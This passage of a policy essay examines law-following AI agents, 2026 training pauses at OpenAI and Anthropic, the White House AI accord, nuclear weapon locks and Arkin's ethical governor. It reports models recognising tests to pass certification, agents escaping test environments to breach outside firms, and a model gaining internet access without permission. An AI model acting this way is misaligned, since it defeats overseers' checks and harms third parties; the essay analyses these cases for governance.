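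Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, describes a way to make the agent itself liable. Spanish law allows people to sue investment funds, and regulators to fine them, although the funds are not legal persons. An AI agent could likewise have its own pool of money to pay damages from, such as a computing budget held in escrow. Victims could claim against this pool, but it could also protect the owner. If the factory's agent had a pool of $500,000 and the owner owed nothing beyond it, the expected penalty for dumping would fall from $50,000 to $25,000.

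Before anyone uses an agent, a regulator could require proof that it follows the law, or only require its developer to publish which laws it has instructions to follow and how reliably it follows them. A government could also require such proof for any agent it buys. It could program its own agents to deal only with certified agents, which would put pressure on owners as the partners do in the example. Courts could let people cancel contracts that a henchman talked them into.

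O'Keefe and colleagues favour checks before deployment for government agents whose lawbreaking would threaten life, liberty or the rule of law. They also want liability, but they don't think it is enough on its own, since an agent's offences are hard to detect and prove, companies may be unable to pay, and officials often have immunity. They are undecided about whether to require checks for private companies' agents, because an approval system could slow innovation and restrict personal freedom.

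No general requirement that AI agents refuse illegal orders appears to be in force in late 2026. In *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) find some support for the idea in California's SB-53 and New York's RAISE Act, but complain of a lack of concrete governance initiatives. Both laws name the risk that a model does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. Naming that risk is much weaker than requiring agents to refuse, and New York's law doesn't take effect until January 2027.

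O'Keefe and colleagues point out that negligence law may already cover some owners of AI henchmen. OpenAI's published rules require its models to comply with applicable laws, though OpenAI can change them. In August 2025, more than forty scholars discussed what a law-following requirement should contain. The Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) summarises their ideas without claiming a consensus.

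### Vague laws, legal harms and bad governments

Lawyers often disagree about what a law requires. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that an agent could act on its best prediction of how a court would rule, as US federal judges do when they apply state law that the state's own courts haven't settled. In making this prediction, the agent would have to ignore the chance of bribing a judge, hiding evidence or getting a pardon, because none of these makes an act legal.

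Many offences also depend on intent, a concept that may make no sense for software. For these, the agent could follow a stricter rule based only on the act, such as never making a false statement to obtain someone's property. Some vending models invented quotes to get cheaper stock, which would probably have violated that rule.

Laws differ by country as well. An agent could be subject to the law of the place where it operates, where its servers are, where its developer or owner is based, or where the affected people live. Kolt and colleagues propose giving agents location data and databases of national law, but they leave open whether legislators, courts, developers or users should decide which law applies. If owners decide, a company could run its agent under the most lenient law it can find, even if the people the agent harms live elsewhere.

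Even an agent that always follows the law will do harm that is legal. If no privacy law forbids it, a shop chain's agent would compile a record of every visitor's movements when its owner asked. Kolt and colleagues accept this and describe legal compliance as a lower bound, to which developers can add other limits. O'Keefe and colleagues don't want law to be the only limit either, but they make it the main one because elected legislatures have a better claim to set limits for everyone than the employees of a few AI companies.

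An agent might also obey the wording of a law while defeating its purpose. Hernandez Delgado argues that an agent trained on the letter of the law will look for loopholes, while one trained on its spirit will have to make the moral judgements that O'Keefe and colleagues hoped to avoid. Kolt and colleagues answer that judges have long had methods for handling this problem, such as reasoning from earlier cases or from the purpose of a statute, and that developers could adapt them. They admit that current systems can't apply the more demanding ones well. Law still has an advantage over ethics here, because a court can settle a dispute about a statute.

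A deeper problem is that certification would depend on tests, and experiments in 2024 showed that capable models can recognise a test and change their behaviour to pass it. An agent might therefore obey the law until it is certified and then break it, which Hernandez Delgado calls "performative compliance". O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that no current training method guarantees obedience to any set of rules. Hernandez Delgado's remedies include monitoring after deployment and a test to catch agents that behave differently in different settings. Both would further reduce the capability available to the buyer.

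The proposal offers least protection where the government is the danger. Kolt and colleagues limit their argument to rules that legitimate institutions make in democratic societies. In a dictatorship, a law-following agent would help enforce the dictator's laws, and a developer who programmed it to refuse would again be choosing values for other people. Democracies have a milder form of the problem, which also affects "any lawful use" clauses in government contracts. Many rules that bind the executive never come before a court, so an agent can't rely on predicting a judge's decision and may have to accept the government's own interpretation. A law-following agent should still refuse to help a president assassinate an opponent, but it would carry out mass surveillance that the legislature had authorised and the courts had upheld.

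## AI companies that paused training or withheld models

In 2026, American AI companies mostly decided for themselves whether to pause training or withhold a model, although officials sometimes intervened. In February, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause unsafe training, citing competition. Yet both Anthropic and OpenAI paused some training that summer, and OpenAI did so again in September.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

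Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a set of voluntary rules on catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon. The first version, from September 2023, required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if progress outran its ability to follow its safety procedures, as PC Gamer quotes it. When Anthropic revised the policy in October 2024, it kept its "commitment not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards".

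Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on February 24, 2026. Williams and Freund call it the most significant update so far in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what the whole industry would have to do to keep catastrophic risk low. Anthropic's own plans include keeping its existing filters against work on chemical and biological weapons. The recommendations for the industry are stricter, and Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

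In the policy, Anthropic explains the change as a collective action problem. The old version bound Anthropic "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". Anthropic argues that if it paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and careful companies would lose their ability to do safety research. An executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor. In a statement to Business Insider, reported by Firstpost, the company also blamed a lack of effective regulation.

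Anthropic concedes in the policy that this situation "has not yet arisen", though the company thought it likely enough to prepare for. Anthropic therefore dropped the promise before a careless rival had tested it, so nobody can know whether the company would have kept it.

### When Anthropic would still delay

Version 3.0 retains a commitment to delay in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models. A model meets the working test for "highly capable" if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one year.

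1. Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
2. Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, has contained the risk. It will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good.

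If a competitor finds a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at a similar cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it, but does not necessarily promise a delay.

These promises don't cover a close race against a careless rival, where the race models predict that developers will cut the most corners on safety. Anthropic would behave much like the leader in Armstrong and colleagues' model, who can be careful only while the runner-up is far behind. The promises also depend on evidence that companies seldom have about each other. If Anthropic can't tell how close a rival is, it lacks "clear evidence" of a lead, and the first promise doesn't apply.

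Anthropic replaced the old rule with duties to explain itself. It must publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. If it justifies going ahead partly by the risks that other companies already create, the report must compare its safeguards with theirs, and the board must approve it. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July 8, still has an appendix of commitments that depend on what competitors do.

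Many people who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its word. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that some of them now think every AI company's safety commitments are worthless, and asks why anyone else should make a promise that Anthropic couldn't keep. The critics have a good point that Anthropic could foresee having competitors when it made its promise in 2023, and a promise to pause matters only when pausing would hurt the company.

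Anthropic replies that a lone pause might make the world less safe. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* partly tests this claim with a model of three racing labs. If one lab cuts capability research almost to nothing, the other two reduce the share of computing power they spend on it from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. This is 27% of what the same limit would achieve if it bound all three labs. A lone pause therefore still helps in the model, but the model leaves out Anthropic's main worry, that a company that falls behind loses its influence over how others build AI.

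### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped their test environment during a cybersecurity test and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A training pause followed, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI has strengthened isolation and network controls after the Hugging Face incident*. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during badly configured tests, Anadolu Agency reported.

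OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the August pause, and The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* covers the one in September. Anthropic announced its pause in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026). The Wall Street Journal reported the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra, and Reuters relayed that report in September. Much of the paused work was *reinforcement learning*, training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores.

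| Decision | What came before it | What stopped, and for how long | What continued | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | The Hugging Face break-in, and early signs that Astra had critical hacking abilities | Reinforcement learning on its latest models for release, two weeks; its largest planned run, longer | Smaller training runs, safety tests | OpenAI restarted the largest run on August 28 and began releasing Astra on September 3 |
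| Anthropic, August | Breaches of three organisations | Higher-risk reinforcement learning, several weeks; outside cyber tests | Other training | Claude Fable 5.1 came out on September 1 |
| OpenAI, September | A research model gained limited internet access without permission | Training and internal use of its most capable models, 11 days | Customers' use of released models | Training resumed on October 1 |
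| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | The model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests | A public release planned for October | Sales of GPT-6 Astra | No new release date in the report |

OpenAI describes the August measures as causing "great cost and delays to frontier research", but doesn't give a sum. A new system that remains in use after the pause monitors the most capable models during training and alerts staff to suspicious behaviour. It adds roughly 20% to the computing power the monitored work needs. Staff who can't rule out a serious breach within 30 minutes are expected to stop the activity. On August 18, a significant amount of work on Astra was still waiting for safer conditions, and OpenAI moved safety research to the front of the queue.

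During the September pause, OpenAI used teams of AI agents to look for ways to escape its research environments. The agents found several. OpenAI says it fixed the weaknesses and warned the makers of the affected software. One flaw was in a widely used data compression tool, so the work also benefited people with no connection to OpenAI.

Outsiders have confirmed only part of this account. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, two groups that evaluate AI safety, found other weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its working safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this. By October the company had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

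### One model, two sets of safeguards

A company can also finish a model and sell it in two versions. In June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards and offered Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to users it had vetted.

Anthropic had already restricted an earlier Mythos model to a small group of partners, such as banks and big technology companies. It gave another 150 organisations access on June 2, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI set similar limits on GPT-6 Astra in September. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and only a small group of testers got the full cyber capabilities at launch, though OpenAI plans to widen access.

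A company loses much less revenue by blocking a dangerous capability for millions of users, while still selling it to the vetted buyers who value it most, than by removing it for everyone. Suppose 1,000 vetted companies would each pay $100,000 a year for a model's full ability to find security flaws, while the general public would pay only $5 million more in total. Removing the ability from every version would cost the seller $105 million a year. Blocking it only for the public would cost $5 million, or 95% less.

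There is also a reasonable safety case for this. A bank that finds security flaws in its own systems protects its customers, and a few hundred known organisations are easier to monitor than millions of anonymous users. But only the vetting and any remaining safeguards then protect other people from the vetted users. Anthropic's system card for the two models warned that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Organisations that pass vetting tend to be well resourced, so a vetting mistake could be serious. The seller also has a financial incentive to keep approving more organisations.

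Government pressure influenced at least some of these limits. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 entirely for several weeks to comply with export controls. When officials found similar capabilities in OpenAI's GPT-5.6, OpenAI had to delay the full release and split the model into restricted tiers.

### Why the companies held back

Officials imposed or prompted the export controls and the GPT-5.6 tiers, so the cause of those restrictions is documented. The only evidence of why companies paused training is the dates of the pauses and the companies' own explanations.

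Harm to outside firms is the explanation that best fits the dates of OpenAI's pauses. OpenAI stopped the riskiest work immediately after the Hugging Face break-in, and again after the September incident. These victims were also better placed to bring a claim than most third parties, because a technology company has lawyers and keeps records of who entered its systems. A woman whom a shop camera misidentifies has neither, and may never learn whose software was responsible. The liability a company can expect (L in the buyer's condition) is therefore much higher when the third party is another company. Still, no public document shows that OpenAI paused to avoid a claim.

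Regulators may have added to the pressure. At the end of September, an official at the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection and competition agency, confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. Axios reported that the investigation had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. It is not public whether OpenAI knew about the investigation when it paused.

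In July, over 1,200 staff at these companies signed a letter calling for more caution. Conviction could therefore explain some of the restraint, but a company acting only to protect its reputation would have published much the same statements. There is even less evidence that pressure from customers contributed. A bank has good reason to avoid a supplier whose agents escape, but neither company has said that customers asked it to pause.

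Self-interest alone could explain part of what happened. OpenAI didn't want its agents to attack Hugging Face, and a developer that cannot contain its agents puts its own systems and secrets at risk. The pauses were mainly about reliability, which means making a model do what its developer intends. The cyber limits on Fable and Astra are a clearer case of restraint towards third parties, because they block requests from paying customers.

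In February, Anthropic removed its general commitment to pause training, and six months later it paused some training anyway. A short pause evidently didn't require a written promise, and the removal shows that the promise wasn't secure enough to rely on for a long one.

### Whether restraint cost them business

Neither company's revenue has visibly suffered. Reuters, citing a single source, reported that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July, even though export controls had taken its two best models off the market for several weeks. The Business Times reported in August that OpenAI's annualised revenue had passed $40 billion. In late September, Axios cited unnamed sources who put it near $70 billion, though that figure may be wrong. Despite the pauses, OpenAI was also seeking investment at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, up from $852 billion in March,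 Bloomberg reported at the same time.

Market position is harder to judge. On September 7, the testing firm Artificial Analysis had GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 tied for first place on its index of model ability. By the end of the month, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was ahead. The September pause can't have caused that change, since it began only two days before Opus 5.5 came out. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra could have deprived OpenAI of a chance to catch up, but the model has no public scores, so nobody outside the company can tell.

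None of these figures measures what the companies would have earned without the pauses, and two weeks is only about 4% of a year. The August pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic probably overlapped, which would have reduced the advantage each gave the other (R). A six-month pause by one company alone would be a much harder test, and no leading company tried one in 2026.

### Attempts to slow every company together

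Pausing together could avoid the problem of pausing alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes companies that increasingly expect to need a slowdown but can't risk slowing down alone. On July 28, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives and chief scientists, published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta among their employers. The number of signatures later passed 1,200.

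The letter asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Automated development means AI systems doing the research that produces their successors. The letter doesn't call for a stop or a pause, as The Decoder points out in *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi supports the letter and reads it as preparation for later coordination.

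This request was probably easier to sign because it didn't oblige any employer to slow down. It also addresses rivals' need to check that a company has limited its training as agreed. In Fudenberg and Koh's race model, slow detection can break an agreement that would otherwise hold.

On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to the news agency ANI, he proposed three steps:

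1. Outside evaluators would work inside AI companies.
2. The companies would coordinate the pace of progress.
3. Governments would cooperate globally.

Anthropic committed itself only to the first step, having an evaluator in the building. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the industry needed to pace itself and promised to match that commitment, while Elon Musk posted "Dario is right". An evaluator can make a company more honest about its risks without slowing its research, so this promise alone did not slow either company. The steps that would slow them down depend on what everyone else does, as in the policy that Anthropic had rewritten in February.

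Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, suggested a few days later that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. He pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns, ETV Bharat reported. The delay shows that a company can hold back a product without an agreement, as OpenAI and Anthropic also did. It doesn't show whether a company would keep waiting if it risked losing the market permanently, which is what the other side worries about.

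President Trump objected for a different reason. He dismissed the idea that AI could take over the world and argued that the United States cannot let China take the lead, according to *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. This is Anthropic's argument about competitors applied to countries. It is a strong objection to America slowing down alone, but a weaker one to the letter, which asks for international tools so that nobody has to.

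### The White House accord

On September 29, Trump and six executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended but did not sign. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. Zuckerberg called it a starting point for industry-wide standards.

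Each company agreed to four layers of control. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes the text at length:

- Internal controls monitor models for dangerous abilities in areas such as cybersecurity and biological or chemical threats.
- An internal team checks that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment.
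- An independent committee of the board receives the results and oversees repairs.

Under the first layer, companies must also keep their models from hacking, or from entering technical systems "in unintended ways". That clause would cover the Hugging Face break-in. It doesn't cover a customer who deliberately uses a model to hack somebody, because that access is intended. The monitoring for cyber threats might catch such a customer, however. The published commitments don't mention deceiving customers or tracking the public.

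The accord also leaves much to the companies it is meant to control. It establishes no common auditor or single way of testing models, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, alleges a giant loophole in the deal and asks who will audit the auditors. Her firm sells AI assurance services, so she has a commercial interest in strict rules for such services, but her question is fair because a company that chooses and pays its own auditor can look for an undemanding one.

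Better safety work could reduce the danger even if nobody slows down. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* models a case in which audits persuade every lab to devote 25% of its computing power to safety research instead of 5%. The chance of catastrophe in the paper's main scenario falls from 75% to 53.6%. The gain is limited because the labs respond to the lower danger by racing harder. If the labs devote the same 25% to safety and also accept a common limit on speed, the chance falls to 4.1%. These figures depend on the guesses behind the scenario, but the mechanism is plausible, since a company with better safeguards has less reason to fear going faster.

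Five days after the signing, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Administration officials met the companies on December 3 to agree on dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) gives December 31, 2026 as the deadline for forming the internal teams and hiring the auditors. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have their board committees review compliance by the same date. None of these milestones requires a company to delay a model while it fixes a problem an auditor found.

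## Weapons built with limits on their own use

The White House accord doesn't physically stop a company from releasing a model, but some US nuclear weapons have had a physical limit on their use since the 1960s. A *permissive action link* is a lock that keeps anyone from arming the weapon without a code. Armed forces accepted it although it made their weapons slightly harder to use. Later proposals go further and would create weapons that can't be used against certain targets or to start a war.

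### Kennedy's locks

By 1960 American nuclear weapons were on NATO allies' bases, though US law called for American custody. Members of Congress who toured the bases late that year saw allied aircraft on some runways with live weapons and a foreign pilot in the cockpit, ready to take off, and one young American sentry on guard. Chet Holifield, who chaired the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1962), later described the arrangement at a closed hearing as "just a token custody on our part". He feared sabotage, espionage or a revolt by local officers. Harold Agnew, a physicist who advised the committee, suggested an electronic lock with a master control held by Americans.

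President Kennedy and his national security adviser stopped sending more weapons to the allies until there were plans for locks, according to the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents. In June 1962 Kennedy ordered locks for every nuclear weapon assigned to NATO commands, whether American or allied troops held it. His order, the White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962), came with a memo from his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner. Wiesner listed four things a lock could try to do, each technically harder than the one before:

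1. Stop one deranged person from setting off a weapon.
2. Meet the legal and political requirements of US control.
3. Prevent American or allied forces from using weapons without authority in a crisis or in battle.
4. Make a weapon useless to a group or a foreign power that seized it.

Wiesner expected the available equipment to be "probably decisive" against a deranged individual and to deter unauthorised use by troops. Meeting the fourth aim would take a weapon that destroyed itself if somebody tried to bypass the lock, and engineers had not yet developed one.

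Most of the bombs and longer-range missiles were to have an electromechanical lock that opened only when it received a preset number. On some bombs, a combination lock would cover the socket for the arming plug until something better was ready. Wiesner thought the cost small, and the administration asked Congress for $23.3 million. He also assured Kennedy that commanders could hold the numbers at any level. If they gave the numbers to the American officer guarding a weapon, it would be as ready to fire as it had been without a lock. That must have made the locks easier to accept, but it also meant that a commander could remove the protection without changing the hardware.

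### What the services feared and what they gained

General Lyman Lemnitzer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told the committee in September 1962 that locks were useful on weapons that allies might get at. He was much less willing to see them on weapons that only Americans held. He warned that a rushed device could leave US forces "disarmed in effect", because a nuclear explosion might destroy the headquarters that held the codes or cut its communications. The committee had promoted the locks, but Holifield agreed with Lemnitzer on this point and saw no need for them on American ships, where they might cause delay.

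Lemnitzer was describing the capability cost (C) in the buyer's condition, which here is the chance that a weapon would fail when a president wanted it to work. In one case the drawback was weight. The locks turned out to be too heavy for the Davy Crockett, a small nuclear weapon that infantry fired from a recoilless gun, according to OpEdNews' *The U.S. Nuclear Presence in Western Europe, 1954-1962, Part II*, a reprint of the Archive's commentary.

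The locks also helped the military put nuclear weapons where it wanted them. Its plan for defending West Germany relied on small nuclear weapons close to the border, where an invading army could overrun them in the first days of a war or a junior officer might fire one in desperation. The computer scientist Steven Bellovin argues in *The secret code is 00000000* (2004) that the locks solved both problems, so the Pentagon could put the weapons further forward at less risk.

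Even with that benefit, the military was slow to install the locks. When two NATO members fought each other in 1974, the US defense secretary learned that many battlefield weapons in Europe still had none. The military took two more years to finish installing them.

### The code that may have been all zeros

Kennedy's order covered weapons in Europe but not the Minuteman, a long-range missile kept in silos in the United States. In August 1963 the Pentagon put off a decision on locks for the missile until a feasibility report was ready (U.S. Department of Defense, *Permissive link for Minuteman*, 1963).

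Robert McNamara believed that, as defense secretary, he had made sure Minuteman missiles had locks to prevent unauthorised launches. Bruce Blair, a Minuteman launch officer in the early 1970s, wrote in *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark* (2004) that the locks existed but everyone knew the combination. Strategic Air Command, which ran the missiles, had set it to eight zeros, and the launch checklist required crews to make sure nobody had dialled in anything else. When Blair told him this in 2004, McNamara asked, "Who the hell authorized that?" The command had worried less about an unauthorised launch than about a lock delaying an authorised one.

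The Air Force denied the story. After press reports revived it, a U.S. House committee asked for an explanation, and the military replied that nobody had ever used a code of eight zeros to enable a Minuteman missile, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014).

Blair (2015) answered with the Air Force's own documents. According to a technical manual in force in 1973, the code switches will "under normal conditions" stand at 00000000. The wording allows for a different setting in wartime, but Blair points out that the launch checklist had no step for entering one. The earliest mention of an unlock code he found in the manuals is from 1978. He also quotes the command's declassified history for 1977, which records that the enabling code had to be removed from the launch centres so that crews could no longer launch on their own. Crews before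 1977 therefore evidently had what they needed to launch, whatever the code was.

Blair is a party to the dispute and chose the extracts himself. But the denial, as reported, covers only his claim about the zeros, and the official history supports his more important claim that the lock didn't stop anyone.

The military seems to have activated the locks, which it had long neglected, because they helped it save money. The command wanted fewer missile crews, so each crew would have to serve more often, and it decided to let one of the two officers sleep on duty. That weakened the rule that two people must always watch each other, but a code sent from outside with the launch order made up for it. In 2004 Blair had mentioned only his own warnings about terrorists, which he published in the same year that the locks came into use. The two explanations are compatible, but the command's history supports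 the one about crews.

Bellovin objects that Blair confused the permissive action link, which sits inside the bomb, with the Minuteman panel, which controlled the missile's launch. He is right about the engineering, but his claim that the locks had nothing to do with America's own launch officers is too strong as an account of what Kennedy wanted, since Wiesner's list includes unauthorised use by "our own or allied military forces".

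The military accepted locks on nuclear weapons where they allowed bolder deployments or smaller crews, and resisted them or made them ineffective where they only added delay. This record is more mixed than the general lesson Blair (2014) drew in a review of Eric Schlosser's history of nuclear accidents, that the need for usable weapons "overrode concerns for their safety".

### A lock on the officer, not on the state

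To order a nuclear strike, a US president reads a code from a card. War on the Rocks explains that if the code matches, the duty officer accepts that the order comes from the president and passes it on. At a Minuteman base, each member of the two-person crew must then cast a "launch vote", according to Air Force Global Strike Command. All of these steps establish who gave the order, without considering who will die. Jacobson (2018), in *Q&A*, reported that no member of the Cabinet could curb the president's authority to order a strike.

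*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) makes the same distinction, noting that the locks constrain individuals but leave the military as a whole free to fire. A comparable device in the shop with the facial-recognition cameras would be a password that only head office knows. It would stop a guard from tracking a customer for his own amusement, but it wouldn't stop the chain from tracking everyone.

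The permissive action link helps protect people in a target city from an attack by a thief or a rogue officer. But a state that installs this lock can still launch any attack it wants, and it gains control over its own forces. The link is therefore a poor precedent for any limit that would stop an attack the state has ordered.

### A program that can withhold fire

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, designed a limit of that second kind. His *ethical governor* is a separate program that sits between an autonomous weapon's planning software and its trigger. Dennis and Fisher (2018), in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, describe how it works:

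1. The planning software proposes an action. If the action could kill, the governor intercepts it.
2. The governor gathers what the system has reported about the situation and turns it into logical statements, such as "the target is in a cemetery".
3. It compares these statements with a list of prohibitions and obligations taken from the law of war and the mission's rules of engagement. If the action breaks a prohibition or leaves an obligation unmet, the governor vetoes it.
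4. If the action passes, the governor estimates the harm to bystanders. It searches for a combination of weapon, aiming pattern and release point that is likely to destroy the target and does as little other damage as possible.

Arkin's group based one test scenario on a 2006 decision by US forces not to fire on a large group of suspected Taliban fighters, whom an American drone had filmed standing in a cemetery in Afghanistan. In the simulation, the planning software finds a group of enemy fighters and proposes a strike. The fighters are lawful targets, but the cemetery is a protected place, so a prohibition applies and the governor withholds fire. The governor never reaches the fourth step, and a more valuable target would not change the result.

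Now suppose that the fighters walk out onto an open road near some houses. The prohibition no longer applies, their commander's order to attack them satisfies the obligations, and the governor compares ways to strike. The figures here are invented:

| Option | Chance of destroying the target | Expected civilian deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Large bomb | 95% | 4 |
| Small missile, released from the north | 85% | 1 |
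| Small missile, released from the south | 85% | 0.3 |

A program can easily reject the northern release, which is no more effective than the southern one and kills more people. Choosing between the bomb and the southern release is harder, because the bomb adds 10 percentage points of success but also 3.7 expected deaths. The bomb is the better choice only for someone who would accept at least 0.37 deaths for each extra point. A person has to set that number in advance because no sensor can measure it, and a commander who finds the governor too cautious can raise it.

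### Whether software can apply the law of war

The governor depends on the two judgements that international humanitarian law requires of every attacker: telling fighters from civilians (*distinction*) and weighing civilian harm against military advantage (*proportionality*).

On the first problem, Arkin and his colleagues stated as a major assumption of their research that "accurate target discrimination" is possible "despite the fog of war", and their scenarios supplied the necessary facts in advance. But even a small error rate could cause many civilians to be marked as targets. Suppose a drone observes 10,000 people, of whom 100 are fighters, and its software classifies 99% of each group correctly. It will correctly identify 99 fighters, but it will also mistake 99 of the other 9,900 people for fighters. Half of the people it marks as targets are then civilians, and the governor, which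 relies on those labels, would not protect them as civilians. Even at 99.9% accuracy, about one in eleven of the people marked as targets would be a civilian.

Nallur (2020), in *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, makes the more basic objection that distinction and proportionality are hard to assess, and therefore hard to turn into constraints. He wrote that no known governor could work out whether a response was proportional. Software has since become far better at interpreting images, which weakens his objection about distinction. Better image interpretation helps less with proportionality, because two honest commanders with the same facts can disagree about what counts as excessive.

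Nallur does see advantages in constraints. They specify what must never happen, so a designer can prove that the program will not take an action it has identified as forbidden, and the program can report which rule stopped it. But the proof covers only the program's reasoning. If the camera system misclassifies a clinic as a barracks, the governor will not detect that the attack breaks a rule. Designers also have to choose the rules in advance, and war produces situations they did not foresee.

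These problems remained when Patell and Guest reviewed the literature. They report that Chavannes and colleagues proposed in 2020 to use such governors to make autonomous weapons comply with the law, but found several technical problems unsolved. Dennis and Fisher describe a non-military follow-up, in which Arkin and a colleague rebuilt the governor to detect trouble between patients with Parkinson's disease and their carers.

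An army that did buy a governor could easily remove it. The program is separate from the software that selects targets, so engineers can disconnect it and still have a working weapon.

### Weapons that recognise only what they must spare

The Australian researchers Jason Scholz and Jai Galliott have proposed a narrower design. People would still choose the target, and the weapon would only check for signs that it must not strike, such as a red cross on a roof or a person surrendering, and turn away if it found one.

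This avoids much of the difficulty with Arkin's design. Nobody has to program a judgement of proportionality, and a mistake is less dangerous, because if the software overlooks a red cross, the missile does what it would have done without the software. Software that overlooked one marked hospital in twenty would still prevent 19 of every 20 mistaken strikes on marked hospitals. It would not protect civilians who carry no symbol, who are nearly everyone in a town.

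The enemy might paint red crosses on ammunition trucks. The law of war already forbids this, but an enemy that expects to win may not care. Each false cross would save a truck and make commanders more suspicious of real crosses, which could leave hospitals worse off than before. A human override would reduce the enemy's gain to a short delay, since an officer who had watched soldiers load the truck could order the attack to go on. But the override would work only while the weapon could receive messages, and jamming, which has increased demand for autonomy in Ukraine, would block them. The designer must then choose whether an isolated weapon should hold fire when it detects the symbol or ignore it, and an army whose enemy cheats will want the weapon to ignore it.

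### Whether an army has its own reasons for such limits

Commanders want some features of these designs for reasons unrelated to protecting civilians. Choosing the smallest weapon that will do the job saves ammunition. Armies would readily buy a weapon that recognises its own side's vehicles because it saves soldiers' lives.

Other supposed benefits come from autonomy rather than the limits on it. Nallur says the main advantage of autonomous weapons is that they keep one's own troops out of danger, but a weapon without a governor does this equally well. If the governor sometimes lets an enemy unit escape, more troops on its own side may die.

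Being able to show lawful conduct is a stronger reason to adopt these weapons. A weapon that records why it fired or held fire gives an officer evidence that he followed the rules. Prosecutors could use the same record to convict him, so an army that expects to break the law will prefer a weapon that keeps no record.

Allies that supply weapons or bases can also demand limits as a condition of their cooperation. The National Security Archive's documents include a demand by the Italian government for "control in the use" of any nuclear weapon on its soil. But the United States supplied the weapons in the 1960s, and Kennedy's locks gave Italy no such control because Americans held the codes.

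The US military later tested these reasons on a larger scale, using staff and procedures instead of hardware. In August 2022 the Defense Department published an action plan to reduce civilian harm, which it justified on both strategic and moral grounds. The plan created a centre to study how to protect civilians and placed specialists in the military's commands. From early 2025, news reports described moves to close the centre and reduce the staff.

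The department's leadership changed between those dates, but the law of war and the arguments about allies and legitimacy did not. The cuts suggest that the benefits (B) were too distant or too uncertain to protect the programme from leaders who gave them less weight, though they don't prove that protecting civilians had made the forces less effective. A limit built into thousands of weapons would take longer to remove than an office, but at the Minuteman bases setting the dials was enough to remove one.

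### Weapons that could only defend

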